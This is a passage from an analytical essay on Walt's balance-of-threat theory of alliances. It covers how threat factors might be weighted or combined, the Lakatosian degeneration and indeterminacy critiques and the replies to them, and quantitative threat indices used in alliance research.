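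Minimum and maximum rules require even more, because they compare a rating on one factor directly with a rating on another. An analyst who says that A's lowest rating is its 1 for intentions needs a reason beyond the numbering to think that this 1 is lower than an 8 for proximity. Strict priority, like dominance, needs only the order of states within each factor.

### When a weighted sum is justified

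Decision analysts have a standard condition for using a weighted sum, called mutual preferential independence. Under the Government Analysis Function's definition, the trade-off between any two factors must not depend on the level of a third. A simpler check, from *Multi-criteria analysis*, is whether one can score an option on each factor without knowing its scores on the others. In the manual's example, a trifle fails this check because how much someone enjoys it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts won't reliably predict which trifle they prefer.

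A more serious example in the manual comes from Ralph Keeney, who helped develop the theory behind these methods. He studied how much blood a blood bank should keep in stock, weighing the risk of running out of a patient's blood type against the waste of expired blood. Blood bank staff did not treat the two as independent, and Keeney ended up with a more complicated formula than a plain sum.

The practical warning sign, according to the Government Analysis Function, is that people asked to judge one factor reply that it depends on another. Walt gave this kind of answer when he wrote that one cannot determine in advance which source of threat will matter most. More specifically, he wrote that the power of others "can be either a liability or an asset". If so, nobody can score a state's power as a source of threat without knowing something about its aims.

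A sum in which more power always adds to threat fits this remark badly. Suppose American power in the Western European example had risen from 8 to 10. In an equal-weight sum, that rise makes the United States more threatening by exactly as much as a two-point rise in Soviet power would make the Soviet Union. But most Western European governments saw a rise in American power as reassuring and a rise in Soviet power as alarming.

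Multiplying the ratings above comes closer, giving the United States 100 and the Soviet Union 3,456. Two more points of power would add 20 to the American score and 1,152 to the Soviet one, because hostile aims, proximity and offensive capability all multiply the effect of power. If American intentions were rated 0, extra power would add nothing. A gate on intentions has a similar effect, since power counts only for states that pass it.

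Even so, neither rule makes power an asset. At best, a friend's power has no effect on the threat it poses. For power to count in a friend's favour, ratings for intentions would have to go below zero for friendly states, so that greater power made a hostile state more threatening and a friendly state less so. Dominance would then fail among friends, because a strong friend could match a weak friend on three factors, exceed it on power, and still be less threatening. Walt's "other things being equal" would hold only for states whose aims were at least somewhat hostile.

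Walt may have meant something simpler: a state's value as an ally and its danger as an enemy are different quantities, and power could raise both. The sum would then still work as a measure of threat, but predicting alliances would also require a rule for the value of allies and a way to weigh that value against the threat.

Sums and products are also more alike than they look. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so multiplying positive ratings ranks states in the same order as adding their logarithms. A product of positive ratings therefore passes the independence test. For example, doubling power makes up for halving proximity whether intentions are at 2 or at 9. The product fails the test when a rating can be zero, fall below a gate, or change sign, because the size or even the direction of power's effect then depends on intentions.

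*Multi-criteria analysis* suggests two repairs that are simpler than a new formula. Analysts can merge the dependent factors into one, for example by rating "hostile power" as a whole, but whoever assigns the rating must still decide how hostility and power combine. Analysts can instead set a minimum and reject any option that falls short, after which it is usually safe to sum the ratings for the rest. For Walt, this would mean excluding states without hostile aims and then adding up each remaining state's ratings.

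The second repair handles Canada's Cold War alliance with the United States better than a sum does. Its main weakness is that its result can change abruptly. Suppose American power, proximity and offensive capability are all 10 from Canada's perspective, and the gate is set at 3. A rise in perceived hostility from 2.9 to 3 would then turn the United States from no threat into Canada's greatest threat. Canada's recent attempts to diversify its trade look more like a gradual response, though governments do sometimes change their minds quickly.

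### The same army under two headings

Walt's sources of threat overlap, which can also distort a sum of their ratings. Aggregate power includes armed forces, so an analyst who adds a separate rating for offensive capability may count the same tanks twice.

Two invented states have the ratings C = (9, 3, 9, 3) and D = (5, 6, 5, 7). With equal weights, C leads 24 to 23. But each state's rating for offensive capability repeats its rating for power. Without the repeated number, D leads 18 to 15. The first calculation gave power half of the total weight, although the analyst meant to treat every source equally.

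Foster and colleagues illustrate the same effect with the Human Development Index. If someone enters education twice and weights the four entries equally, education counts for half of the total. The rankings don't change if the two education entries share the original one third, because duplicating a factor does no harm as long as its combined weight stays the same.

Power and offensive capability are not exact duplicates, though. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives a good test for duplication, using the example of a drug company that rates new compounds on commercial value and medical need. Compounds for widespread, serious diseases tend to score highly on both. Suppose two compounds have the same forecast earnings and differ only in medical need. If the company still prefers the one that meets the greater need, medical need includes something that forecast earnings leave out.

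Walt's contrast between mobile armies and fortifications passes this test. If two states match on everything else, almost any neighbour would fear the one with the invasion force more, so offensive capability matters in addition to power. Power still matters when two states have the same invasion force, because the one with the larger economy can replace its losses and build a second army, which makes it more dangerous in a long war.

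Both sources therefore belong in the calculation, but each needs a narrower definition. One solution is to count population, industry and technology as aggregate power, and forces that can attack as offensive capability. The two ratings would still be correlated, since rich states can buy more tanks, but correlation alone is not double counting. Commercial value and medical need are correlated too, and the drug company has reasons to care about both.

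Correlation between factors makes dominance more common, as the Human Development Index showed, but it means each factor adds less information. *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth 2013) examines this connection between robust rankings and redundancy. If power, proximity, offensive capability and intentions always rose together, dominance would rank every pair of states, and Walt could have kept Waltz's single factor.

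## The charges of indeterminacy and degeneration, and the replies

Critics made two charges against balance-of-threat theory in the late 1990s. In 1997 the political scientist John Vasquez argued that it was part of a degenerating research programme, a line of theories that supporters keep revising to account for failures without predicting anything new. Two years later Jeffrey Legro and Andrew Moravcsik argued that the theory was indeterminate, because Walt had given no weights for the four sources of threat. A theory can have either fault without the other, since supporters could add an exact formula just to account for a failure, and a theory without a formula can still improve on the one before it.

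Both attacks were aimed more broadly at realism, the school of thought to which Waltz and Walt belong. Realists explain international politics mainly through competition for power and security among states with no government above them. Vasquez concentrated on balancing because it is one of realism's central ideas and many scholars had worked on it.

### Vasquez's four signs of degeneration

Vasquez took his standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Karl Popper had argued that scientists should reject a theory when observation contradicts it. Lakatos replied that supporters can always rescue a theory by adding an assumption or redefining a term, and that some rescues are good science. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, two astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 observers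 found Neptune close to the predicted position. If the astronomers had instead declared that Uranus obeys a slightly different law, they would have removed the contradiction without predicting anything new.

Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories instead of a single one. A revision is theoretically progressive if it predicts a novel, unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of what it predicts. A revision that fails either requirement is degenerating.

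Vasquez turned this into four signs of degeneration:

1. The revision mainly introduces a new concept or wording that explains away contrary evidence.
2. It points to no new facts beyond that evidence.
3. It makes no new predictions, or none of them has passed a test.
4. After several revisions, the family of theories contains contradictory predictions, so at least one of them is likely to pass.

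The reason for demanding new facts is that a scholar who designs a revision to fit a piece of evidence already knows what that evidence shows, so the evidence cannot also test the revision.

The fourth sign is largely Vasquez's own extension of Lakatos. Suppose three theories make incompatible predictions about an alliance, and each has a 30 percent chance of being right by luck. At most one can be right, so a school that took credit whenever any of the three succeeded would have a 90 percent chance of claiming success by luck.

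### From T to T' to T''

Vasquez labelled the theories in order, with T for the original and a prime mark for each revision:

| Label | Theory | What it expects states to do |
|---|---|---|
| T | Waltz, balance of power | Ally against the strongest state |
| T' | Walt, balance of threat | Ally against the most threatening state |
| T'' | Schweller, balance of interests | Often side with the stronger state, especially for gain |

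Vasquez credited Waltz with an unusually clear prediction. Waltz had treated bandwagoning as the opposite of balancing, so evidence could contradict him, and Vasquez thought it did when Walt found that states had not balanced against power. But Walt presented his own theory as a refinement of Waltz's, and Vasquez thought the name "balance of threat" made the change look smaller than it was. The Cold War alliances suggested a flaw in Waltz's reasoning about power that a similar name did not repair.

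In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Schweller argued that Waltz and Walt had taken the viewpoint of satisfied states, which mostly want to keep what they have. Dissatisfied states want more, and often join a strong state to share in its gains. As Vasquez pointed out, Schweller's broader definition of bandwagoning made it easier to find. Joining a strong country that one has no reason to fear counts as bandwagoning for Schweller but not for Walt.

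A hypothetical country lives in a world of several great powers. The strongest is distant and friendly, while a weaker one is close and hostile. If the country joins the hostile neighbour against the strongest power, its choice supports Waltz. If it joins the strongest power against the neighbour, its choice supports Walt, and if it also hopes to gain some of the neighbour's territory, its choice supports Schweller. If it stays out, its choice fits Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder's 1990 revision of Waltz's theory, which says that states sometimes pass the buck, leaving others to confront the danger. Vasquez complained that realists had not said which of these choices would count against realism.

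Vasquez expanded the argument in a book the following year and added a real example. Michael Mastanduno, another realist, had found that after the Cold War the security policies of major states fitted Walt's theory better than Waltz's. American economic policy seemed to fit Waltz's better, because the United States pursued economic advantage over other major powers with little regard for its security strategy towards them. Vasquez thought both findings counted against realism, since realists had usually held that governments subordinate trade to security. Marxists or mercantilists could explain the economic finding at least as well. With two balancing theories available, Mastanduno could match each finding to one of them.

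Vasquez's criticism of Walt does not depend on the missing weights for the four sources of threat. If Walt had published exact weights in 1987, T' would still have been a response to the failure of T, and realists could still have claimed support from both. Vasquez thought the degeneration was collective. He accepted that evidence could refute each version on its own, and that Walt and the others were competent scholars doing what their field had trained them to do.

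### Walt's reply

The *American Political Science Review* printed several replies alongside Vasquez's article. In one of them, *The Progressive Power of Realism*, Walt (1997) objected that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model. He also argued that Vasquez had understated the diversity of realism, mistaken ordinary disagreement for decay, and overlooked much of the progress realists had made. Walt was especially unhappy with Vasquez's treatment of his work and called that treatment "both inconsistent and demonstrably inaccurate".

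Vasquez answered that Lakatos was still central to how political scientists judged theories. As part of his evidence, he cited a colleague who had measured the entries for Lakatos in the Social Science Citation Index and found that they averaged 10.5 inches a year between 1980 and 1995. The length of the entries proves little about how seriously anyone took the method. A Chinese-language article on the misuse of Lakatos in international relations, *科學研究綱領方法論在國際關係學門的誤用*, reports a more careful count by Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman. Of the 100 journal articles they found on international relations or foreign policy that cited Lakatos from 1971 to 1997, 84 did not discuss what was distinctive about his method.

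Walt's objection to Lakatos does not settle the matter either, because a theory built to fit known evidence still needs a test on other evidence, even if Lakatos was wrong about how physics and chemistry advanced. Statisticians apply the same principle, independently of Lakatos, when they check a model on fresh data. Walt replied that an adjustment that resolves an anomaly is an advance even if it leads to nothing else, because it answers a puzzle. That is a rather low standard, since almost anyone can find an answer to a puzzle after seeing the outcome.

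Walt also warned that Vasquez's reading of Lakatos would justify abandoning most theories in social science. Vasquez denied this because a verdict of degeneration requires several revisions over some time, none of which produces new and confirmed content. But Walt's theory was a single revision. Vasquez said it already showed all four signs of degeneration, even though he had defined the fourth by what happens after several revisions, so his case is better against the whole sequence of revisions than against Walt's theory alone.

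Walt was mostly right that diversity among realist theories doesn't count against realism. If three forecasters predict rain, snow and sunshine, one of them will nearly always be right, and nobody thinks this discredits weather forecasting. The problem arises only when realists credit one theory's success to realism in general, as they sometimes do. Walt, for example, told the Fletcher Security Review in 2024 that realism had "a much better track record" than its rivals in explaining how countries behave. But he and Waltz give different accounts of whom states should have opposed in the Cold War, so that case can't count as a success for both.

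### What counts as a novel fact

The disagreement about Walt's own theory was over whether it had predicted anything new. According to Vasquez, Walt offered two examples of new facts from his research: states had not balanced against the United States during the Cold War, and Eastern European countries had failed to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez replied that neither could count as new, because the failure of states to balance against power was the same evidence that had created the problem for Waltz's theory, and further examples of it were by definition more of that evidence. To be progressive, Walt's theory had to predict something else.

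This rule seems too strict. Einstein's theory of gravity explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, and it also implied smaller drifts for Venus and the Earth. An astronomer who measured those drifts would be testing Einstein's theory, even though they are the same kind of anomaly as Mercury's. Similarly, Walt had already published his theory when he applied it to Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan in his 1988 study. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that even a long-known fact should count as novel if it wasn't among the problems a theory's author set out to solve. By that definition, Walt's later cases have a good claim to novelty, but the Cold War coalition that puzzled him as a student does not.

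Vasquez also wrote that Walt's theory had no content beyond the evidence against Waltz, but Walt's claims about proximity and offensive capability go further. Neither claim follows from the observation that states don't balance against power alone, and either could turn out to be false.

Events since 1987 offer better tests because the theory could not have been built to fit them. When the Fletcher Security Review asked Walt how the theory had held up, he cited the Gulf coalition, the Nordic countries' entry into NATO and the reaction of China's neighbours, and added that he was probably not the most objective judge. Waltz's theory is a useful comparison. In 1997, according to Vasquez, Waltz expected American predominance to lead China, Japan or both to balance against the United States. Japan is still an American ally nearly thirty years later.

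Walt can explain Japan's loyalty to the United States, since China is much closer to Japan and has territorial disputes with it. But he could also have explained Japan turning against Washington, since the United States had far more aggregate power than China. If Walt had fixed the weights of these factors in 1987, Japan's loyalty might have been the kind of new and risky prediction Vasquez was asking for. Vasquez's complaint was not about the missing aggregation rule, but the lack of one weakened Walt's reply.

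### The other replies of 1997

Waltz (1997), in *Evaluating Theories*, accused Vasquez of distorting Lakatos and argued that the ultimate test of a theory is explanation rather than prediction. He thought test results are always problematic, because a theory partly determines what its users count as a fact. This helps Walt only a little, because an explanation of a past event should still show why it happened instead of the obvious alternative. If the same four sources of threat could explain Western Europe joining either superpower, they do not explain why it joined the United States.

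Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, raised a different problem. They said that Vasquez had misstated Lakatos's criteria and had confused neorealism, Waltz's version of realism, with the claim that balancing is a common foreign policy. Waltz thought that balances of power tend to form whether or not any government aims at one, so a finding about what individual governments usually do tests his theory only indirectly.

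Schweller (1997) made a related point in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, defending the revisions, including his own. He argued that recent realists had not disproved Waltz's proposition about balancing, but had mostly added facts about individual states to turn a theory of international politics into a theory of foreign policy. A theory of international politics describes overall patterns, such as the tendency of dominant powers to meet resistance, while a theory of foreign policy should predict what a particular state will do. On this view, Walt needed weights because he was attempting something more ambitious than Waltz had. Waltz could claim that dominant powers tend to meet resistance eventually without ranking the Soviet Union against the United States from France's point of view.

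Of the replies, only Christensen and Snyder's *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances* (1997) claimed to pass Lakatos's test outright. They wrote that their revision of Waltz's theory explained more than the original, did so economically, had worked in new areas and did not contradict the original's core. Walt might have made the same claims for balance-of-threat theory, and most of them would hold up fairly well. The weakest would be that it did not contradict the core of Waltz's theory, because Waltz had deliberately left intentions out.

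The exchange became a standard text for students. Elman (2003), in *Realism and the Balancing of Power*, reprinted it with new contributions.

### Legro and Moravcsik on the missing weights

In *Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (1999), Legro and Moravcsik agreed with much of what Vasquez had written, but they did not think that realism was beyond repair or that balancing was a good test of it. They observed that nearly every theory of international politics predicts that states will ally against threats, since a rational government has few other reasons to form a military alliance. The theories differ over which states will seem threatening and when.

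They wanted a school of thought to be coherent and distinct from its rivals. They named three rivals to realism. Liberals, in their sense, explain what states do by what domestic groups want. Institutionalists stress international rules and organisations, and what they called the epistemic school stresses shared beliefs. To remain distinct, realists should explain events mainly through material power.

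Legro and Moravcsik argued that Walt had put perceived intentions into the same variable as economic resources, military technology and geography without specifying in advance how to weight them. They called this a source of "fundamental indeterminacy", said that numerous critics had noticed it, and quoted Walt's admission on page 22 that he could not provide such a weighting.

Legro and Moravcsik then turned to Cold War Europe, which they considered arguably the most important set of alliances of the twentieth century. Power alone predicts that Western Europe would have opposed the United States, and Walt used intentions and geography to reverse the prediction. They asked how anyone could judge, even in principle, whether the case confirmed his theory without a clear weighting of these factors.

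Suppose France, Italy and West Germany had all joined Moscow around 1950. A defender of Walt could have pointed to America's enormous economy, its navy and its atomic bombs, and concluded that Western Europe had balanced against the greater threat. If the theory could fit either outcome, the real one gives it little support. Vasquez reached a similar conclusion about the same evidence for an unrelated reason: this coalition was part of the failure that had prompted the theory. Walt's most famous example is therefore among his weaker evidence, even though his judgment about it was sensible.

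The last part of their argument was that Walt's concept of threat left almost no rival explanation to test it against. It excluded "virtually no potential cause of rational balancing", because anything that makes one government fear another can count as evidence of aggressive intentions. Their main example was ideology. Walt found that ideology had only a modest effect, but they pointed out that he had tested a crude version, in which governments ally with others that profess the same doctrine. Scholars more often argue that states ally *against* ideologies that look aggressive, and Walt counted such ideologies under intentions. Arab nationalism, Hitler's plans for expansion and Soviet Marxism-Leninism all entered his explanations this way.

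Ideas could even count as a source of power. Legro and Moravcsik quote Walt's remark that the most important source of power in the Arab world was the ability to shape one's own image and those of one's rivals, which is much what an advocate of the epistemic school would argue.

They wrote that this borrowing from other schools concerned them more than the indeterminacy did. They repeated the point in footnote 93, where they explained that their objection went beyond the missing weights because the concept of threat absorbs nearly every plausible rival explanation. They did credit Walt with showing convincingly that states form alliances mainly to balance.

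The same footnote cites Waltz in their support. In his 1997 reply, Waltz had written that Walt had "unfortunately taken the imaginative application of the theory to be a new one". This verdict is less harsh than it sounds, because someone applying a general theory to a particular case can reasonably use judgment, as an engineer does when choosing a safety margin for a particular bridge. If Walt was only applying Waltz's theory, nobody should expect universal weights from him. But he would then have to give up his claim to have produced a better theory.

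### The letters of 2000

Legro and Moravcsik thanked Walt, among others, for repeated and detailed corrections and rebuttals of their analysis of his work, so he had evidently argued with them before publication. He did not take part in the published correspondence that followed. In the summer of 2000, Peter Feaver, Gunther Hellmann, Schweller, Jeffrey Taliaferro and William Wohlforth answered the article in five letters to *International Security*, published as *Brother, Can You Spare a Paradigm?*

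None of the replies defended Walt on weights. Only Hellmann named him, to say that the whole quarrel was about labels. Hellmann saw little harm in Walt calling himself a realist and his critics preferring other names for themselves.

Feaver argued that realists care about consequences as well as causes. On his account, a government may ignore power for domestic or ideological reasons, but it will usually suffer for it. This defense of realism would lead to a different test of Walt's theory. A researcher would ask whether states that failed to oppose the greatest threat came to harm, but would still need to know which threat was greatest. Feaver himself warned against calling a policy unwise merely because it had failed.

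Schweller's letter contains the best argument for including intentions at all. He wrote that a state can use its power to attack others or to protect them, and cited the Marshall Plan, America's aid programme for post-war Europe, as an example of power that helps others reach their goals. Nobody can predict foreign policy without knowing what a government wants to do with its power. That seems right, and it justifies having intentions on Walt's list, but it does not help anyone decide how much weight to give them relative to a large army next door.

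Taliaferro came closest to stating a rule. He wrote that realists can allow domestic politics and ideology some influence on foreign policy as long as the distribution of power and its trends remain the primary determinants. Read as a statement about weights, this puts aggregate power first and leaves the other factors unranked. It would still not support Walt's account of the Cold War, because with the illustrative ratings for 1950, every order of importance that put power first left the ranking of the two superpowers undecided.

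In his closing exchange with Legro and Moravcsik, Wohlforth conceded that the lack of good measures of power was a major problem for many realist theories, but said that theories about beliefs and preferences had measurement problems just as bad. Legro and Moravcsik replied to all five writers that their own central claim was "essentially unanswered", because nobody had shown how recent realists' explanations differed from those of other schools. They said that Taliaferro's condition would still exclude Walt's analysis of the Cold War, which gave most of the causal weight to factors other than power.

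That reply depends on an assumption about the weights, which the critics had complained were missing. If distance and the Red Army account for most of the threat in Walt's explanation, it is largely material after all, though it still doesn't rest on aggregate power. Legro and Moravcsik could reasonably say that Walt had left them to guess the weights.

### What follows from the missing rule

Three of the critics' objections are easy to confuse: that Walt gave no weights, that nobody could refute his theory, and that it was not realist. The missing weights do make the theory indeterminate when each of two states is ahead on at least one component of threat, although a rough limit on one weight can be enough to settle the ranking, as the Cold War ratings showed.

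The objection that the theory isn't realist arises because Walt treated intentions as something that can vary independently of power. It has little to do with weights, since Legro and Moravcsik would have had the same complaint about intentions if Walt had weighted all four sources equally. Whether the theory counts as realist matters for deciding which school deserves credit for a successful explanation, but it matters much less to a government that wants to know whether its neighbours will unite against it.

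The theory can still be refuted without weights. Suppose one of a state's two potential enemies is stronger, closer, better equipped to attack and more hostile than the other. By dominance, it is the greater threat under any weights. If the state joins it against the other enemy even though capable allies are available, that choice is evidence against Walt's theory. A single case would not refute the theory, since Walt claims only that balancing is more common than bandwagoning, but he would be wrong if most states in this position did the same.

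Some possible counterexamples come from the Napoleonic Wars. Schweller had cited Prussia, Austria, Russia and Spain as states that bandwagoned in those wars, and Vasquez pointed out that they were under threat at the time. Prussia is an especially clear case. In 1812 it sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia, although France was stronger than Russia, had soldiers on Prussian soil, had the most formidable attacking army in Europe and had taken about half of Prussia's territory five years earlier. Walt can answer that he expects weak states without useful allies to bandwagon, and Prussia in 1812 was weak and surrounded.

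The Soviet Union's pact with Germany in August 1939 is harder for Walt to explain. Germany was closer than Britain or France, had a larger industrial economy at home than either, and was rearming for conquest under a leader who had written about taking land in the east. British and French delegations were in Moscow to discuss an alliance when Stalin chose Hitler. A defender of Walt could reply that Stalin doubted Britain and France would fight, or that he was only buying time. Both readings are plausible, but they rely on the exception for states without useful allies. Walt did not say how unreliable an ally must be before it stops being useful, and assigning weights to the four sources of threat would not settle that question.

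Legro and Moravcsik's claim that Walt's theory excludes almost no rival also needs qualifying. They were writing about the causes of *balancing*, and governments form alliances for other reasons too. Jack Levy and Michael Barnett, whose work Vasquez cites, found that in Egypt and other developing countries domestic needs often mattered more to alliance decisions than external threats did. Deborah Larson found that states with similar strength and international positions differed in whether they bandwagoned. She attributed this to weak domestic institutions, which led some rulers to seek a powerful partner to stay in office. If these motives, which are rational, explain most alliances, Walt is wrong.

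Walt's theory can also be tested through his practice of asking whom leaders feared. If a government's private records show that it considered one country its greatest threat, and it allied with that country despite having good alternatives, the case counts against him without any formula for ranking threats. However, this test makes very little use of his four sources of threat. It tests only the claim that governments oppose whoever they fear most, and Vasquez thought hardly anyone needed a theory for that. He was too dismissive, since American officials had spent decades assuming that frightened countries would give in. But the claim is narrower than Walt's, because it doesn't predict which country a government will fear.

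## Formulas built to measure threat between states

Researchers who study hundreds of alliances at once can't read the diplomatic history of each one to find out whom the members feared. They need a number for the threat facing each state in each year, so they have to choose an aggregation rule, or at least a substitute for one. The American political scientist J. David Singer had already proposed a rule in 1958 that multiplies a state's estimated capability by its estimated intent.

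Many later scholars avoided the problem by counting disputes, that is, how often one state had threatened, displayed or used force against another in the previous five or ten years. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, points out that this count is meant to capture aggressive intentions and leaves out aggregate power, proximity and offensive capability. A low count is also hard to interpret, because it may mean that the danger has passed or that an alliance is deterring an attack.

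### Adding up the unfriendly powers

Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, studied why governments break or renegotiate alliances before they are due to expire. One of their hypotheses, which draws on Walt, is that an alliance becomes less valuable when the threat that prompted it declines. The treaties were little help in identifying that threat, since only 90 of the 304 in their sample named a state as one.

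They therefore built an index that first filters states and then adds up the power of those that remain. To count as a threat to a country, a state must be its neighbour or a major power, must have no alliance with it, and must have a foreign policy sufficiently different from its own. Leeds and Savun judged the last point by the S score, a measure of similarity that runs from −1 to 1, and set the cutoff at the historical median of 0.775. The formula is:

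Threat to country i = sum of CINC scores of all states that pass the filters

CINC, the Composite Index of National Capability, measures a state's share of world power. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), a statistical study of military disputes, lists its six components: military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. The score is the average of a state's share of each, which makes it a weighted sum with equal weights. Two of the six components measure population, so population gets a third of the total weight and city dwellers are counted twice.

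In the terms used earlier, this formula is a set of gates followed by a sum. Power is the only one of Walt's four sources of threat that it measures by degree. It treats proximity and aggressive intentions as yes-or-no tests, and exempts major powers from the proximity test. Offensive capability enters only through the number of soldiers and the military budget, so an army stationed in fortifications adds as much as one of the same size and budget built for invasion.

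Because of the gates, a powerful ally adds nothing to the threat. An outside state can become less threatening by growing weaker or by bringing its foreign policy closer to that of the country concerned.

Leeds and Savun found that when the threat to either member had fallen by more than 30 percent since the alliance was signed, the risk of an early end rose by 62 percent. This supports their hypothesis only weakly, because the result was not statistically significant at the other cutoffs they tried between 10 and 50 percent, although a fall in threat went with more early endings at every cutoff. They described their threat measure as "quite approximate and probably very noisy". A change of more than 10 percent in a member's own power raised the risk by 88 percent, and that finding was much less sensitive to the choice of cutoff.

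### What a list of allies reveals about intentions

The S score is meant to indicate intentions, but Leeds and Savun, like most of its users, calculated it from alliances, assuming that two states with similar lists of allies probably want similar things. According to *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, researchers have used alliances as a substitute for intentions since 1975, first with Kendall's tau and later with the S score.

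*Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity* (2026) argues that alliance data are a popular way to measure foreign policy similarity because scholars already have them. States sign alliances for many reasons, so a shared ally is weak evidence of a shared outlook. Some researchers give more weight to alliances with powerful states, but the paper argues that for recent years both the alliance measure and this weighting are anachronistic.

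The substitute can fail badly. Two hostile neighbours with no allies have an S score close to 1 because their lists of allies are both empty, so the filter removes each from the other's list of threats. In 1990 Iraq and Kuwait both belonged to the Arab League's joint defence treaty. Under the rule that allies pose no threat, Iraq added nothing to the threat facing Kuwait on the day before the invasion. Denmark has been an American ally since 1949, so the rule would also put the American threat to Denmark in 2026 at zero, despite Washington's talk of using force.

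Similarity scores also have no direction. India's score with China is the same as China's with India, but in the 1950s Nehru was seeking friendship with a government that would later attack India. Votes in the United Nations, the other common substitute, have the same defect. They also depend on what is on the agenda, and a government can vote with its neighbour on decolonisation or disarmament while planning to take a province from it.

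Besides being inaccurate, the filter on allies makes the index circular as a test of Walt's theory. After France signed the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, the index would exclude the United States from the threats to France and keep the Soviet Union. That matches Walt's judgment, but it follows from the alliance he wanted to explain. If France had allied with Moscow instead, the index would have excluded the Soviet Union. This makes bandwagoning, in Walt's sense, impossible by definition. The filter does less damage to Leeds and Savun's own study, which examines when existing alliances end rather than whom states choose as allies. It could still affect their result, because a country that allies with a former enemy reduces its measured threat.

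### Power without intentions, and power at a distance

According to Campbell, Jesse Johnson, a political scientist who studies alliances, measured threat in 2017 as the probability that a challenger would win a dispute, judged by its capabilities and military spending relative to the target's. The simplest formula of this kind divides the challenger's power by the two states' combined power. A challenger with 6 percent of the world's power facing a target with 2 percent would get 6/8, or a 75 percent chance of winning.

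Johnson found strong evidence that threatened states seek allies. The measure uses aggregate power and offensive capability, which avoids the circularity of the alliance filter. But it has the opposite weakness of ignoring intent, which Campbell sums up as "teeth without intent to bite". By this measure, the United States would have been an overwhelming threat to Canada throughout the Cold War. Such errors matter less when a researcher is looking for an average tendency across thousands of cases, but they make the measure a poor guide to which state a particular government will fear.

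Even a good measure of foreign threats would miss some reasons for allying. *Threats at Home and Abroad* (2021) notes that earlier studies struggled to find a consistent link between external threat and alliance formation, and suggests that they had ignored civil conflict. In data from 1946 to 2009, external threats led to defence pacts, while internal threats led to agreements to consult. A government worried about rebels may want a partner even if it considers no foreign state dangerous.

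Proximity is easier to put into a formula than intentions. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued in 1962 that a state's strength declines as it operates further from home, at a rate he called the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest form:

Strength at distance d = strength at home − (gradient × d)

In *The War Trap* (1981), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who modelled decisions to go to war, used a more elaborate discount. He raised a state's share of world power to an exponent that grows with the journey:

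Adjusted power = power^log₁₀(days of travel + 10 − e)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A journey of 2.7 days gives an exponent of 1 and leaves power unchanged. A longer journey gives a larger exponent, which shrinks any number below 1. A ten-day journey gives an exponent of about 1.24. A state with 20 percent of the world's power then counts as having 13.6 percent, about two thirds of its original share. A state with 2 percent counts as having 0.8 percent, well under half of its original share.

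That difference is plausible, since a great power has the ships and bases to fight far away and a small one usually doesn't. It also makes power and proximity interact. In a plain sum, moving a state closer raises its threat by the same amount whether it is the Soviet Union or Luxembourg. Under Bueno de Mesquita's discount, proximity matters only to the extent that the state has power for distance to reduce. The calculation leaves out intentions, however, so using it doesn't require deciding how much to fear a friendly state next door.

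### Learning the weights from past conflicts

A researcher can also estimate the weights from past conflicts. The usual method is to record which of many pairs of states fought in each year, then estimate how much each factor, such as a shared border, changed the odds of fighting. The estimated weights can then be used to calculate a probability of conflict for any pair, including pairs that have never fought.

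Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, used this approach to explain defence budgets. They estimated each pair's probability of a dispute that killed somebody, and combined a country's probabilities across its possible opponents. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one fatal dispute is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)...

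where p₁ is the probability of a dispute with the first opponent, and so on. In data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, a rise of one percentage point in a country's combined probability went with a rise of about 3 percent in its military spending. This is evidence about internal balancing, not about alliances.

The rule within each pair of states is normally a logistic regression. It adds weighted factors to get the logarithm of the odds of a dispute, so each factor multiplies the odds. If a shared border multiplies the odds by 5 and a territorial claim multiplies them by 2, a pair with both has 10 times the odds of a pair with neither. This rule is compensatory, and it is closer to a product than to a sum when disputes are rare.

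Estimated weights most directly answer the complaint that Walt never supplied any. But they describe what has made fatal disputes more likely, which may differ from what makes governments afraid. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other for forty years and took great care not to fight. A model fitted to fighting could easily underrate dangers that both sides worked to avoid. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a country's enemies may be allies of one another, and a war with one can bring in the rest.

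*Forecasting military expenditure* tested how well the same model of spending predicted later budgets. A country's past military spending and its institutional and economic characteristics were especially useful predictors. Variables describing the security environment helped less. Because last year's spending already reflects last year's threats, this result doesn't show that threats are unimportant to budgets, but it does suggest that a new threat estimate adds little for someone who already knows the old budget.

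The International Futures model, a long-range forecasting tool at the University of Denver, has to project threats decades ahead. The Pardee Center's *IP Equations*, part of the model's documentation, defines threat as the probability that one country will militarily challenge or go to war with another. An office of the CIA sponsored much of the work on what drives it. In outline:

Threat = base level + change due to power + change due to other factors

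The base level comes either from a pair's record of past disputes or from a prediction based on features such as a shared border and territorial claims. The other factors include how democratic the countries are. Users can keep a forecast tied to the historical record or let it move towards the predicted level over time. The historical record contains information about India and Pakistan that no general formula would pick up, but a forecast of American–Russian relations based on the Cold War would have been badly wrong in the 1990s.

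The Pardee Center notes that proximity may be the best single predictor of which countries have fought, but is nearly useless for predicting how a threat will change. Proximity therefore belongs in the base level.

### One country under two indices

The filter-and-sum index and the combined dispute probability each produce one figure for the threat facing a country, so they can be compared directly. Suppose a country has three possible opponents, none of them allies. X and Y are its neighbours, and Z is a distant major power. The numbers are invented.

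| Opponent | Share of world power | S score, year 1 | S score, year 2 | Dispute probability, year 1 | Dispute probability, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2% | 2% |
| Y | 3% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4% | 9% |
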